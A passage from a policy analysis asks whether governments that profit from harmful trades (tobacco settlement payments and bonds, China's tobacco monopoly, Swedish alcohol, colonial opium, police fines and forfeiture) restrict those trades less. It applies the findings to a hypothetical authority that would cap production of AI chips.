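The agreement lets states spend the money on anything, although several attorneys general had said it should go to health, particularly to preventing smoking. Haile reproduces figures from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending. The states received $52.6 billion in fiscal years 2000 to 2005, including $16.1 billion from selling bonds backed by future payments. With interest and money carried over between years, they allocated about $56 billion.

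| Use, fiscal years 2000–2005 | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 16.8 | 30.0% |
| Budget shortfalls | 12.8 | 22.9% |
| Not yet allocated | 6.6 | 11.9% |
| General purposes | 4.0 | 7.1% |
| Infrastructure | 3.4 | 6.0% |
| Education | 3.1 | 5.5% |
| Payments on tobacco bonds | 3.0 | 5.4% |
| Tobacco control | 1.9 | 3.5% |
| Tobacco regions and growers | 2.0 | 3.6% |
| Social services, reserves and tax cuts | 2.4 | 4.3% |

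The states gave slightly more to tobacco growers and the regions where they farm than to tobacco control. The health category is also broad, covering hospitals, insurance and research, much of it unrelated to smoking.

States quickly changed how they used the money when their budgets came under strain. Johnson and colleagues report that states put none of it towards budget shortfalls in 2000 and 2001, 36 percent in 2003, 44 percent in 2004 and only 4 percent in 2005. In the 2003 crisis, Idaho put more than 90 percent of its payments towards its deficit and California about three quarters. The payments equaled only about 1 percent of states' general fund spending, but a state already cutting services could not easily have replaced them. Many states were therefore fiscally dependent on the money, at least in those years.

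State spending on tobacco control has stayed low. States spent about $658 million on it in 2011, according to *State Tobacco Control Program Spending* (Huang, Walton and colleagues, 2015). The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a health advocacy group, put the figure for fiscal year 2023 at about $733 million, which is less than in 2011 after adjusting for inflation. The $733 million was under 3 percent of the roughly $27 billion that states expected to collect that year from the settlement and tobacco taxes.

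### The Illinois appeal bond

In March 2003 a judge in Madison County, Illinois, found that Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, had defrauded consumers, and ordered it to pay $10 billion. To appeal, the company had to post a $12 billion bond. It warned the state attorneys general that the bond might leave it unable to make its $2.6 billion settlement payment on 15 April.

The attorneys general of 37 states and territories then asked the court to reduce the bond. They argued that "many State programs, including vital public health programs, depend on MSA payments" and warned of an immediate shortfall in revenue. The judge lowered the requirement to $800 million in cash and a $6 billion note. The company won its appeal in 2005. After the threat to their payments, several states capped the bond that a court could demand in tobacco cases, for example at $25 million in Kansas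 and $150 million in California.

In the brief, state officials who had sued Philip Morris for harming their citizens took its side in a case that other consumers had won, and they gave their own budgets as the reason. Haile's account doesn't establish that the brief changed the judge's mind, since Philip Morris was asking for the same thing and had its own arguments.

The states, though, wanted to keep a large debtor solvent, as any creditor would, not to increase smoking. They might have done the same for a company that sold something harmless. They acted together because they faced losing a large payment within weeks. A slow decline in smoking would have cost them more in the end but would never have caused an emergency. A halt in chip production would be much more like the missed payment than the slow decline.

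### Did the money weaken tobacco control?

The 3.5 percent that states spent on tobacco control was small, but they had spent even less before the settlement money came. In *Special Interest Groups and the Allocation of Public Funds*, Singhal (2006) compared state spending on tobacco control before and after the first payments arrived in the middle of fiscal year 2000. The number of states spending at least 50 cents per person rose from six in 1999 to 34 in 2001. Excluding five states that already had large programmes, average spending rose from 4 cents to $2.78 per person.

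Singhal also found that states that received more settlement money spent more on tobacco control. Each extra dollar of settlement money per person raised this spending by about 20 cents, while an extra dollar of income in the state did not raise it. Current smoking rates did not explain the difference. The agreement permanently fixed each state's share, based mainly on what smoking-related illness had cost the state in the early 1990s, so a state couldn't get more money by changing its policy.

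The 20 cents and the 3.5 percent are compatible because they measure different things. Singhal estimated the 20 cents by comparing states with larger and smaller payments, and she counted spending from every source. The Government Accountability Office counted only what states allocated from settlement money, and included the proceeds of bond sales in the total. Johnson and colleagues used data for 2002 to 2011 and found a weaker link of 8 to 10 cents for each dollar of payments.

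Singhal's explanation is that politicians were repaying the anti-smoking groups that had helped to win the lawsuits. If politicians kept all the money for other purposes, interest groups would have less reason to help raise funds in future. Consistent with this, states that had filed lawsuits increased their tobacco control spending by $3.45 per person, compared with $1.41 in states that had simply joined the settlement. Whatever the reason, her results do not fit well with the idea that settlement money made states more lenient on smoking. The states with the largest payments had the most to lose from falling sales, yet they increased tobacco control spending the most.

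Cigarette taxes also rose. Sloan and Trogdon studied state taxes from 1990 to 2002, controlling for fixed differences between states and for changes in smoking rates, politics and budgets. With these controls, cigarette taxes were 8 cents a pack higher in 1998 than in 1990 to 1992, and 10 cents higher from 1999 to 2002. Beer taxes, used as a comparison because brewers had not faced similar lawsuits, showed no significant change. *Cigarette Taxes and the Master Settlement Agreement* (Trogdon and Sloan, 2006), a later version of the study, also found an increase of about 10 cents. Average cigarette taxes rose by nearly 90 percent between 1998 and 2002, so the settlement can account for only part of the rise.

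Sloan and Trogdon think the lawsuits weakened the tobacco lobby, which had kept taxes down. Their results also suggest that states wanted the revenue, since those with weaker budgets raised cigarette taxes more but did not do the same with beer taxes. They acknowledge that they had only a few years of data after the settlement, and that the large increases in 2002 might have been a response to the recession. News about the industry's conduct was also turning the public against smoking at the time.

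These findings can be reconciled if dependent states favour anti-smoking measures that raise revenue and neglect those that only reduce sales. A rough calculation shows why they might. Suppose smokers in a state buy 100 packs at $3.05 each, including 40 cents of state tax. An advertising campaign that cut sales by 4 percent would cost the state $1.60 in tax and, if its share of the settlement is average, about 3 cents in settlement payments. The state would also have to pay for the campaign. If it instead raised the tax by 30 cents, sales might also fall by about 4 percent, since studies that Haile cites find that a 10 percent rise in price reduces consumption by 3 to 6 percent. The state would then collect 70 cents on each of 96 packs, or $67.20 instead of $40, for the same health benefit as the campaign.

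The tax increases fit this explanation well, and so does the early record on smoking in public places. In Sloan and Trogdon's data, only one state changed its category of clean-air law between the settlement and 2002. But many states later passed laws that reduced smoking and brought in no money. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the number of states that banned smoking in all workplaces, restaurants and bars rose from zero at the end of 2000 to 25 at the end of 2010. If dependence on tobacco revenue had been a strong obstacle to such laws, they should not have spread so fast, particularly since the 2008 recession had made the money more valuable.

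Prevention spending is harder to interpret. It stayed well below the CDC's recommendations, as the explanation would predict, but prevention would be short of money even in a state with no tobacco revenue. Most of its health benefits arrive decades later, while schools and hospitals need the money now. The explanation therefore accounts for how eagerly states raised taxes, and perhaps for some of the neglect of prevention, but it does not show that dependent states protected smoking in every policy.

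The lesson for a chip cap may be that revenue affects which methods an authority prefers. Even an authority that could raise more at auction by tightening the cap would gain no revenue from persuading companies to need fewer chips, and it might lose some, because weaker demand would lower the price of its permits.

### Selling the future payments

A better test would compare states that still depended on the payments with states that did not. Securitisation nearly provides this comparison, because a state that has sold its payments no longer loses settlement income when smoking declines.

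To make such a sale, a state usually sets up a separate corporation and sells it the right to the payments. The corporation raises the money by issuing bonds, which it repays as the tobacco companies pay. New York City did this first, in 1999. Johnson and colleagues count 18 states and the District of Columbia that had issued bonds by November 2011, with a total face value of $47 billion, though some replaced earlier bonds. Most states used the proceeds to cover budget deficits, directly or indirectly. California's corporation issued $3 billion in bonds in January 2003, and about $2.5 billion of that reached the state's general fund. Most of the rest went to reserves, early interest payments and the discount investors received on the bonds.

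Jody Sindelar and Tracy Falba argued in 2004 that selling the future payments to bondholders would reduce the states' conflict of interest, and Haile agrees. Bondholders then bear the loss if smoking falls, so the state can discourage smoking with less worry about its budget. Under the terms of Michigan's bonds, for example, the state owed investors nothing if the tobacco payments fell short. Haile would extend the idea to ordinary taxes on harmful products. Health groups objected that states would get only 30 to 40 cents for each dollar of future payments and would spend the money on short-term needs.

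Haile cites the Illinois case as support for his view. He notes that seven states that did not sign the brief (Alabama, California, Connecticut, Illinois, Missouri, New York and Wisconsin) had already sold some or all of their payments. If that is right, it suggests that states with less at stake saw less reason to help Philip Morris.

The claim does not hold up well. Connecticut and Illinois are missing from Haile's own list of states that had securitised. Johnson and colleagues date the first Illinois bonds to December 2010, more than seven years after the brief, and New York State's first bonds to June 2003, two months after it, although New York City and some counties had sold their own shares earlier. Their table shows sales before April 2003 only for California and Wisconsin. It lists no bonds from Alabama, Connecticut or Missouri, although Haile's list includes Alabama and Missouri.

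Alaska is an even clearer problem. Its attorney general, Gregg Renkes, headed the brief, yet Alaska had pledged 80 percent of its payments to bondholders in 2000 and 2001, and it appears in Haile's list. Iowa, Louisiana, New Jersey, Rhode Island, South Carolina, South Dakota and Washington had also sold bonds by then, and they all signed too if Haile's seven were the only securitising states that stayed out. Selling the payments evidently did not stop Alaska from defending them. It still had the other 20 percent to lose, and a default might have made it harder to borrow again.

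Johnson and colleagues tested whether securitisation affected spending on tobacco control in 46 states from 2002 to 2011. They controlled for fixed differences between states, national changes from year to year, and factors such as budget balances and unemployment. States that had securitised spent $5.98 million a year less on tobacco control, when average spending was about $13 million. But when they measured spending per person, the difference was 47 cents, against an average of $3.50, and was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a cut of about $1.50 to an increase of nearly 60 cents, so the data are compatible with a large harm or a small benefit.

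Another limitation is that the method relies on states whose status changed during the study, and only about a dozen did, judging by the dates in the bond table. States often sold bonds because they were short of money, and that shortage might have led them to cut tobacco control anyway. Controlling for the budget balance may not remove this problem.

Selling the payments also reduces a state's financial interest in cigarette sales but takes away money that might have paid for prevention, and the study cannot separate these opposite effects. Johnson and colleagues' figures count payments as going to a state even after it has sold them. They estimate that each dollar of payments is associated with about 10 cents of tobacco control spending, so a state that gave up $60 million a year (the average state's payment was $153 million) might cut this spending by $6 million for lack of cash alone.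 Haile could therefore still be right that selling removes a reason to protect smoking, but there is no sign that states spent more on fighting smoking after they sold.

Washington State sold 29 percent of its payments in November 2002 without cutting its tobacco control funding. *Effective Tobacco Control in Washington State* reports that this funding rose from about 20 cents per person in 2000 to $2.90 in 2002 and $4.81 in 2005. The share of adults who smoked fell from 20.7 to 17.6 percent between 2000 and 2005, a slightly larger drop than in the country as a whole. A state that sells only part of its payments keeps some income to spend on prevention, but it also keeps some of the conflict of interest.

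Even a state that sold all its future settlement payments would have kept most of its financial stake in smoking, because the states collected $15.6 billion in cigarette taxes in 2008 and only $8.2 billion from tobacco settlements. Some sales also left part of the risk with the state. In its January 2003 deal, California took part of the price as a residual certificate, a claim on money left over after the bondholders have been paid. Later that year, when investors were nervous, California and New York had to promise that their governors would ask the legislature for money if tobacco payments fell short.

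States still use these bonds. Pennsylvania, which had kept its payments for almost 20 years, borrowed $1.5 billion against them in 2018 to cover a deficit. Ohio's bond authority refinanced its debt in 2020 with about $5.4 billion of new bonds, some of which run until 2055. Ohio's leaders in 2026 are still living with a deal their predecessors made in 2007, when the state first sold its payments to raise cash. Investors, meanwhile, have seen cigarette sales fall faster than in the settlement's early years. The Federal Trade Commission reported that the major manufacturers sold 173.5 billion cigarettes in 2022, almost 9 percent fewer than the year before.

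### Haile's case for earmarking

Haile would rather states earmark the money than sell it. He argues that if they spent tobacco revenue only on preventing smoking and treating the illnesses it causes, a fall in smoking would reduce both the revenue and the need for it. He warns against earmarking for unrelated purposes, because a state that builds schools with cigarette money depends on people continuing to smoke. Earmarking varied widely in 2005. Vermont reserved all its tobacco tax revenue for the health care of poor residents, while Arkansas reserved 2.5 percent of its cigarette tax, for meals and transport for the elderly. Haile concedes that states short of money are unlikely to accept strict earmarking, and that most already depend on tobacco revenue for other things.

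The proposal also has a timing problem. When people stop smoking, the payments fall within a year, but former smokers may develop cancer or lung disease decades later. A health programme that relied on the payments would lose income well before former smokers stopped needing treatment.

The states would probably have sided with Philip Morris even if they had spent the money on tobacco control, though Haile believes otherwise. A missed payment would have stopped anti-smoking programmes while just as many people were smoking, so the programmes' managers would have had good reason to ask for a smaller bond. The attorneys general made a similar argument when they told the court that public health programmes depended on the money.

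## Do governments that own a harmful trade restrict it less?

American states take a share of what private tobacco companies earn, while some other governments make and sell cigarettes themselves. The Examination's *When governments own tobacco companies, who watches out for your health?* (2025) counts 17 countries, plus Taiwan, that own at least part of a tobacco company. Together those companies make more than half of the world's cigarettes.

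Public health researchers disagree about whether state ownership makes smoking easier or harder to control. Tobacco Reporter's *The Contortionists* describes 2015 research in which the doctor Scott Hogg set out three views. The first is that a government that earns money from cigarettes will always hesitate to reduce smoking. The second is that the problem is having the same officials sell cigarettes and discourage their use, so separating the two jobs would help. The third and most hopeful is that a government could order its own company to shrink the trade, which private shareholders would never accept.

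### China's tobacco monopoly

The China National Tobacco Corporation, or China Tobacco, had 96 percent of the country's cigarette market in 2022, according to The Examination's *China Tobacco by the numbers*. Its regulator is the State Tobacco Monopoly Administration, and *Trends in Disease Burden Attributable to Tobacco in China, 1990–2017* calls the two "effectively the same organization". *The relation between cigarette taxes and older adult smoking* explains that the administration also controls the margins between factory, wholesaler and shop, so it can decide how much of a tax increase smokers pay. When the government raised cigarette taxes in 2009, the monopoly absorbed the increase and shop prices hardly changed.

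China's tobacco industry generated a record 1.65 trillion yuan ($243.5 billion) in profits and taxes in 2025, up 3.5 percent from the year before (Main 2026, *China has the world's largest smoking population*). The treasury could receive slightly less, because the state tobacco company may keep some of the profit. NDTV's *Xi Vowed To Curb Smoking*, relaying New York Times reporting, puts the sum at about 7 percent of government revenue. It is closer to 5 percent of the 33.1 trillion yuan in taxes and fees reported for the year (Cheng 2026, *China hits 33.1t yuan in tax revenue, achieves 2025 target*). Either share would be hard to replace quickly, especially since a property slump has cut local governments' income from land sales.

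Some Chinese cities depend on tobacco far more than the country as a whole does. *세계 담배 절반 태우는 중국…시진핑도 못 건드리는 막강 돈줄*, by the Korean journalist 정, also draws on the New York Times and reports that tobacco taxes made up more than half of Kunming's city budget in 2024 and 20 percent of Changde's tax revenue in 2022. Tobacco money also supports other national programmes. According to NDTV, China Tobacco put more than $1 billion into one of the country's largest banks in 2025 and is an important backer of a $100 billion semiconductor investment programme.

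The clearest evidence that the monopoly has weakened tobacco control concerns smoking in public places. In 2014 the legislative office of China's cabinet published draft rules for a national indoor smoking ban, but the government did not adopt them. *Subnational smoke-free laws in China* attributes most of the opposition to the tobacco administration. According to NDTV, the administration successfully resisted a national ban around 2017, after which responsibility fell to local governments, whose enforcement has often been weak. The same conflict occurred locally in the city of Xinyu, where health officials wanted to make some public places smoke-free and the tobacco bureau proposed covering only primary and middle schools, according to 정.

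The monopoly can also influence policy from inside the government. The Examination reports that China has routinely included three or more China Tobacco employees in its delegations to meetings on the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. China also gave the company a seat on the committee that sets tobacco control policy and let it weaken the treaty's Chinese translation. *Smoking cessation* (Murphy and Crossley, 2019) describes tobacco lobbying in China and Japan as "shadowy dialogues between government officials". Such lobbying is harder for outsiders to see than a private company's campaign.

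Sales figures are weaker evidence, because incomes in China rose enormously while sales grew, and people would probably have bought more cigarettes whoever made them. China Tobacco sold 76.92 billion packs in 2000 and 127.48 billion in 2014, an increase of 65.8 percent, according to *Effects of global and domestic tobacco control policies on cigarette consumption*. NDTV reports that Chinese consumption rose by 39 percent between 2003 and 2023 while sales in the rest of the world fell by 26.4 percent.

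A need for money does not explain why China's cigarette taxes are low. China last raised its consumption tax on cigarettes in 2015, from 5 to 11 percent. Wholesale sales in the first month were 15.9 percent lower than a year earlier, according to a machine-written timeline in Caixin Global's *China urged to raise tobacco taxes as health costs outpace industry revenue* (2026). (Shops may have stocked up before the increase, so one month is a poor guide to smoking.) Yet studies cited in *Trends in Disease Burden Attributable to Tobacco in China* suggest that another yuan of tax on each pack would bring in 65 billion yuan more, so a government that only wanted revenue would have raised the tax again.

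Some of that 65 billion might come out of the profits of China Tobacco, which the state owns, so the state's net gain would be smaller than the tax it collected. Growers and factory workers also depend on the number of cigarettes made, and a city like Kunming could lose from lower output even if the central government gained. This may be why the monopoly has protected output at the expense of revenue. If so, it is too simple to assume that an authority will choose the cap that earns it the most money, because that leaves out the people who work in the trade.

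The monopoly has been much stricter with e-cigarettes, which compete with its cigarettes. In 2022 the government gave it authority over e-cigarettes, and new rules banned flavours and restricted where shops could sell them. Health concerns could justify these rules, but the rules also protected cigarette sales. American states had a similar financial reason to pursue manufacturers outside the tobacco settlement.

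China partly separated the two jobs in 2018, when the national health commission took over work on the tobacco treaty from the industry ministry, which also supervised the monopoly. China still has no national indoor smoking ban. In March 2026 a former deputy head of the tax administration became the monopoly's party secretary, according to Caixin Global's *China appoints taxation veteran to head state tobacco monopoly* (2026). The appointment is consistent with the government valuing the monopoly for its revenue. It may also reflect a wish for a reliable outsider, since a court sentenced a previous head to 16 years in prison in 2025.

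### Does selling the company help?

Thailand owns a tobacco company too, but keeps it out of health policy. The finance ministry has managed the company, while a committee chaired by the health ministry sets tobacco policy. By law, no committee member may come from an agency with a potential conflict of interest. Thailand has raised cigarette taxes and required graphic warnings and plain packaging. The Examination reports that the state company's sales fell by half between 2013 and 2022. Smoking fell less than those sales did, because some of the company's customers switched to Philip Morris after a tax change in 2017.

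Thailand's record shows that a government can own a tobacco company and still restrict smoking severely. It doesn't show that the separation caused those restrictions. The Southeast Asia Tobacco Control Alliance, a campaign group, credits "political will", and the government's determination to reduce smoking might explain both the committee and the strict laws.

Vietnam's experience also suggests that a government can restrict a harmful trade it owns. Its tobacco industry was largely state-owned, and *The development of Tobacco Harm Prevention Law in Vietnam* (Higashi, Khuong and colleagues, 2011) identified the health, trade and finance ministries as the main players in drafting a tobacco law. The ministries had competing interests, but Vietnam passed a comprehensive law in 2012.

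Ethiopia signed the tobacco treaty in 2004 but took about a decade to ratify it. *Tobacco control and prevention efforts in Ethiopia* lists state ownership of the country's tobacco company among the reasons for the delay. In 2017 Japan Tobacco International bought the government's share for $1 billion, according to *Tobacco industry corporate social responsibility activities and other interference*. Ethiopia passed a strong tobacco law in 2019. The timing fits the idea that ownership had been an obstacle, but Ethiopia ratified the treaty while it still owned the company, and the industry kept interfering in policy after the sale.

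Private owners can also be better at selling cigarettes. After several former Soviet states privatised their tobacco monopolies in the 1990s, consumption rose sharply. Anna Gilmore and Martin McKee compared these countries in 2005 and found that smoking increased where multinational companies invested and barely changed elsewhere. The new owners advertised more and distributed cigarettes more efficiently. The National Cancer Institute (2020) nevertheless concludes from consumption trends in individual countries that privatisation is "not inherently bad for tobacco control". The effect of privatisation probably depends on whether a country passes effective tobacco laws before it sells its monopoly.

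A government that keeps only a minority stake can still have a conflict of interest. Japan's government owns more than a third of Japan Tobacco, and The Examination reports that Japan's foreign ministry complained when Bangladesh raised taxes that affected the company. Bangladesh's government also owns shares in a tobacco company. *'A contradiction between our state and the tobacco company'* (Abdullah, Wagner-Rizvi and colleagues, 2022), based on interviews with officials, campaigners and researchers there, found that a draft guideline for protecting health policy from the industry had stalled amid heavy industry interference.

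Broader comparisons do little to settle the question. Daniel Malan and Brett Hamilton compared countries with and without significant state ownership and found no clear differences in health policies or the burden of disease. The press release announcing their report, PR Newswire's *Conflicts Among State-Owned Global Tobacco Companies and Governments Impede Tobacco Control Efforts* (2020), gives no figures for this comparison. The foundation that funded the work had received $80 million from Philip Morris International in each of the two previous years, and the release recommends newer nicotine products of the kind that Philip Morris sells. The comparison could also miss real effects of state ownership, because countries that kept their monopolies differ in income and politics from those that sold them.

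*Controlling corporate influence in health policy making* assessed 155 parties to the tobacco treaty against 24 recommendations for keeping the industry out of health policy. On average, governments had implemented only 16 percent of the recommendations. This average includes governments with and without tobacco companies, so it cannot show whether owners did worse. But because it is so low, most governments without a tobacco company must also have left the industry plenty of access to health policy making.

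### Alcohol without private profit in Sweden

Sweden's state has sold alcohol both to raise revenue and to limit drinking. In the eighteenth century, crown distilleries encouraged people to buy legal spirits so that the treasury would earn more. Towns later developed a very different system, which *Sweden. Its People and its Industry* traces to Falun in 1850 and, in its fuller form, to Gothenburg in 1865. Under the Gothenburg system, a town gave its spirits trade to a company whose shareholders received only ordinary interest on their capital, and the remaining profit went to purposes useful to the community. Pub managers had no reason to push spirits either, because they earned a share of the profits on food and non-alcoholic drinks instead (*The Gothenburg licensing System (part one)*, 2018).

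The system removed private profit, but much of the surplus went to town treasuries. Towns could use it to keep local taxes down, so taxpayers stood to gain from drinking. Joseph Rowntree and Arthur Sherwell, British temperance reformers who studied the system around 1900, considered this a serious flaw. They preferred Norway's version, in which the companies supported charities and public amenities instead of relieving local taxes.

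An 1894 law in Norway directed most of the surplus from spirits sales to the state, and Sweden also moved the money from the towns to the national government in the early twentieth century. Towns then no longer kept the proceeds from selling more spirits. The national government could still come to depend on this money, but it was less involved in deciding how many pubs each town should have.

The critics had identified a bad incentive, but they had not shown that it led towns to sell more alcohol. Any effect would be hard to find in national figures, because the companies never controlled the whole trade. In the early 1900s, about 75 holders of old private licences still handled around 40 percent of Sweden's spirits.

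Today's retail monopoly, Systembolaget, dates from 1955. It sells nearly all the stronger alcohol that Swedes buy in shops, though small producers have been able to sell limited amounts to visitors since 2025. The company may not use its monopoly to maximise profit or try to sell more alcohol (IMIT, *Systembolaget What does good look like*, 2026). It reports to the health ministry, and its task is to minimise the harm from drinking (University of Victoria, 2017). In 2017 it made a profit of about 282 million kronor on revenue of 29.4 billion, or roughly 1 percent.

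Sweden, Norway, Finland and Iceland use their alcohol monopolies to limit the number of shops, shorten opening hours and prevent discounts. The Examination reports that people in these countries drink well below the European Union average. The University of Victoria team used a model to estimate that abolishing Sweden's monopoly would increase drinking per person by 20 percent if specialist private shops replaced it and by 31 percent if grocery shops sold alcohol. The team assumed there would be far more shops than Sweden has now. A government could achieve some of the same restraint by licensing only a few private shops, so the estimates do not isolate the effect of public ownership.

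The Swedish government also still taxes every bottle, so it keeps a financial interest in drinking, though alcohol taxes are a small part of its revenue. But it has stopped the people who run the shops from benefiting when customers buy more.

European law gives Sweden another reason to keep this arrangement. The European Union's court accepted the monopoly in 1997, provided that it does not discriminate between suppliers. Butler (2022) questions whether the court would decide the same way today, since it now gives more weight to the free movement of goods. If Systembolaget pursued profit, its monopoly would be much harder to justify on health grounds.

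### How colonial governments gave up opium

In the nineteenth century, colonial governments in Southeast Asia commonly sold merchants the exclusive right to deal in opium in a district for a few years, an arrangement historians call a revenue farm. Most of these governments later took over the trade and sold opium through state monopolies. In an interview with Georgetown University, the political scientist Diana Kim said that opium provided 50 percent of local taxes in its peak years. These governments depended on opium far more than China's national government depends on tobacco, yet by the 1940s all the main colonial beneficiaries were closing opium shops and punishing people who broke the new rules.

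In *Empires of Vice* (2020), Kim argues that local officials played a large part in turning colonial governments against opium. The administrators who managed the opium trade also wrote reports about it, and over several decades they came to describe opium as a problem for the colonial state itself. According to Berridge's (2021) review of the book, earlier historians emphasised growing medical opposition to opium, moral campaigns against the trade and international controls under the League of Nations.

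In Burma, officials wrote about the ruin of Burmese opium users, and in 1894 the government banned most Burmese from using the drug while allowing other groups to continue. In British Malaya, officials worried about depending on opium revenue. In the 1920s, the government of the Straits Settlements, which included Singapore, began paying part of its annual revenue into a reserve fund to replace the opium money. In Kim's account, officials who relied on opium revenue also helped to argue against it.

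Outside pressure could have mattered even if Kim's explanation is right. Foreign criticism could make officials look harder for local problems, and the officials' reports could make it easier for governments to give in. War also contributed, by removing the revenue that would have made a ban expensive in 1920. Japan occupied most of the region from 1942, so the British and Dutch had already lost their opium income when they announced in 1943 that they would not restore the monopolies.

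Heavy dependence on revenue therefore did not protect the opium trade forever, but the change took about half a century, from the 1890s to the 1940s. A delay that long would make a chip cap useless if better algorithms lowered the safe level every year.

### Telling ownership from dependence

| Trade | Seller | Reliance on the money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes in China | State | About 7 percent of government revenue, and over half of Kunming's budget | Monopoly helped to block a national smoking ban |
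| Cigarettes in American states | Private companies | Settlement payments equal to about 1 percent of general fund spending, plus cigarette taxes | Taxes rose and many states banned indoor smoking |
| Alcohol in Sweden today | State | Small, and the seller may not maximise profit | Few shops and no promotions |
| Opium in colonial Southeast Asia | Private merchants, then the state | Up to half of local taxes | Ban after several decades |

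China owns its tobacco company and Sweden owns its alcohol retailer, Systembolaget, but they have given these companies opposite tasks, so ownership alone cannot explain the difference. Dependence on the revenue explains more of it. Losing Systembolaget's profit would barely affect Sweden's budget, while some Chinese cities could not pay their staff without tobacco revenue. But colonial governments in Southeast Asia had drawn up to half of their local taxes from opium, and they still ended the trade. Four cases are also too few to separate the effect of dependence from that of the countries' other differences, including how much influence voters have.

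Ownership and dependence probably weaken restrictions in different ways. Officials who depend on cigarette money have a reason to resist restrictions. Ownership can give the people who sell cigarettes a formal role in deciding on those restrictions, as it did in China. Thailand gave its state tobacco company no such role, and its tobacco laws are among the strictest in the world.

### Selling chips or selling permission to make them

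A chip authority could own the factories and sell the chips, or it could sell permits to companies that make them. In the worked example with a cap of 4 million chips, an authority that owned the factories would take in $320 billion and spend $80 billion on production, leaving $240 billion, the same amount it would get by auctioning permits. Its profit would peak at a cap of 8 million chips, as permit revenue would.

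If the managers of state-owned chip factories cared more about sales than profit, they would want a looser cap than an authority that auctioned permits, because sales would peak at $500 billion with a cap of 10 million chips. The $80 billion spent on production would also pay workers and suppliers, who could press the government to keep the factories busy. China's tobacco monopoly, with its growers and factory cities, suggests that this pressure could be considerable. Either kind of authority would lose income in a halt, but one that owned the factories would also have to leave them idle.

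A government that owns its chip makers can control production more easily in some ways than one that sells permits to private firms. It knows what its chips cost and how many it has made, whereas a permit seller has to inspect private factories. It can also cut production without compensating anyone who has paid for the right to continue. Colonial governments had this problem with their revenue farms, which rented opium rights to merchants. Merchants who had bid too much asked for lower rents when sales fell, so officials had a reason to worry about weak demand even though the rent was supposed to be fixed. State monopolies removed the merchants, but every sale then added directly to government income.

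## Do regulators that live on fines and fees decide differently?

A chip authority might resemble an ordinary regulator more than a tobacco monopoly. Many regulators get part of their budget from the people they regulate, through fines, seized property or fees. The rules on who keeps this money vary between places and have changed over time, so researchers can compare thousands of agencies instead of a handful of national monopolies.

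### Traffic tickets in lean years

*Red Ink in the Rearview Mirror* (Garrett and Wagner, 2009) found that the number of traffic tickets in North Carolina counties rose after local revenue fell. Speeding is equally dangerous whether or not the local government is short of money, so the budget should not affect the number of tickets. The paper compared tickets issued between 1990 and 2003 with local revenue in the previous year. According to Live Science's *Recession Could Spur Traffic Citations*, the data covered 96 counties, and each one-point drop in revenue led to about 0.32 points more tickets the following year, so a 10 percent drop would mean roughly 3 percent more tickets. The paper found no matching fall in tickets when revenue rose.

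This effect is surprising in North Carolina because the state's constitution gives the proceeds of fines to the county's public schools, so the police who write the tickets don't keep the money. A New York Times map, described in the newsletter NC Rabbit Hole, shows more than 700 municipalities that get over a tenth of their budgets from traffic fines and fees, and none of them is in North Carolina. Counties pay some of their schools' costs, so fines could still relieve a county's budget. But that incentive is indirect, and something else that changes in hard times might explain part of the rise.

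Police in Massachusetts were also more likely to fine drivers, and fined them more, where property taxes brought in less, according to *Political Economy at Any Speed* (Makowsky and Stratmann, 2009), a study of traffic stops in 350 municipalities. *Local Government Dependence on Criminal Justice Revenue and Emerging Constraints* (Graham and Makowsky, 2021), a review of this research, reports that whether the driver lived in the town also mattered. Drivers from elsewhere can't vote out the officials who want the money. Chip buyers outside the member states would be in a similar position.

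In a second study, Makowsky and Stratmann found that accidents fell when towns short of money issued more tickets. Harvey (2020), also covered in the review, compared towns in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan that may keep sharply different amounts of their fine revenue. Towns that kept more had more active police and safer driving, with only a small change in the number of tickets. If police would otherwise enforce traffic laws too little, a financial reward may bring enforcement closer to the right level.

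A chip authority that kept the fines for smuggling might likewise inspect more thoroughly. But permit sales would reward it for choosing a particular rule, rather than for catching people who break one, as fines do. The traffic studies therefore show that officials respond to money, but are weaker evidence of how officials would set a cap.

### When police keep what they seize

Under civil asset forfeiture, American police can take property they suspect is connected to a crime, even if its owner has not been convicted. In most states, the police may keep the proceeds. *To Serve and Collect* (Makowsky, Stratmann and Tabarrok, 2019) reports that fines and forfeitures equalled 15 percent of the average police department's operating expenses in 2012. They equalled nearly a third in one department in ten, and more than 90 percent in one in a hundred.

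Some departments try not to depend on this income. The police chief of Columbia, Missouri, called it "pennies from heaven" and said his department avoided spending the money on things it needed to rely on. By contrast, the US Department of Justice found in 2015 that officials in Ferguson, also in Missouri, routinely urged their police chief to bring in more revenue.

Makowsky and colleagues studied whether such pressure changes whom the police arrest. They tested whether a local budget deficit affects arrests differently in states that let police keep seized property than in states that don't. Simply comparing arrests in the two groups would be misleading, because the states also differ in other ways. The data cover 31 million arrests by 4,874 departments in 36 states from 2002 to 2012.

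They conclude that arrests of Black and Hispanic people for drugs and drunk driving rise with deficits where police can keep the proceeds. Their estimates support a slightly different reading. The table applies those estimates to a county whose deficit grows by 10 percentage points of its spending.

| Arrests | Police cannot keep seizures | Police can keep seizures |
|---|---|---|
| Black, drugs | −12% | +0.5% |
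| Hispanic, drugs | −8% | +1.5% |
| White, drugs (not significant) | −1% | 0% |
| Black, drunk driving | −15% | −0.5% |
| Hispanic, drunk driving | −13% | +0.2% |
| White, drunk driving (not significant) | −7% | −1% |

*Calculated from the coefficients of Makowsky and colleagues, treating the deficit as a fraction of spending.*

As deficits grew, arrests of Black and Hispanic people fell where police couldn't keep the money, perhaps because departments had less to spend, but hardly changed where police could keep it. The revenue therefore seems to have prevented cuts in profitable arrests rather than raised them above their usual level. There was no significant effect on total drug arrests. For violent crime, where arrests rarely bring in money, there was no clear effect on arrests of Black or white people and only a weak one on arrests of Hispanic people.

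Makowsky and colleagues suggest several reasons for the racial difference. Black sellers more often deal on the street, where police can see them, and arrests in Black neighbourhoods may provoke less political opposition than arrests near a university.

The study's results are probably less certain than they appear. Only five of the 36 states barred police from keeping most of what they seized, and these account for 11 percent of the observations. Makowsky and colleagues calculated their margins of error as if counties were independent, although the law varies only between states.

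Even so, the pattern is plausible, and a chip authority short of money might behave similarly, protecting the staff who run the permit auctions and cutting work that brings in no revenue, such as inspecting old data centres. Goldstein, Sances and You found something similar among police in *Exploitative Revenues, Law Enforcement, and the Quality of Government Service*. Police solved violent crimes at significantly lower rates in cities that got a larger share of their revenue from fees. Graham and Makowsky add that smaller municipalities account for most of this effect.

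### When the county takes the money back

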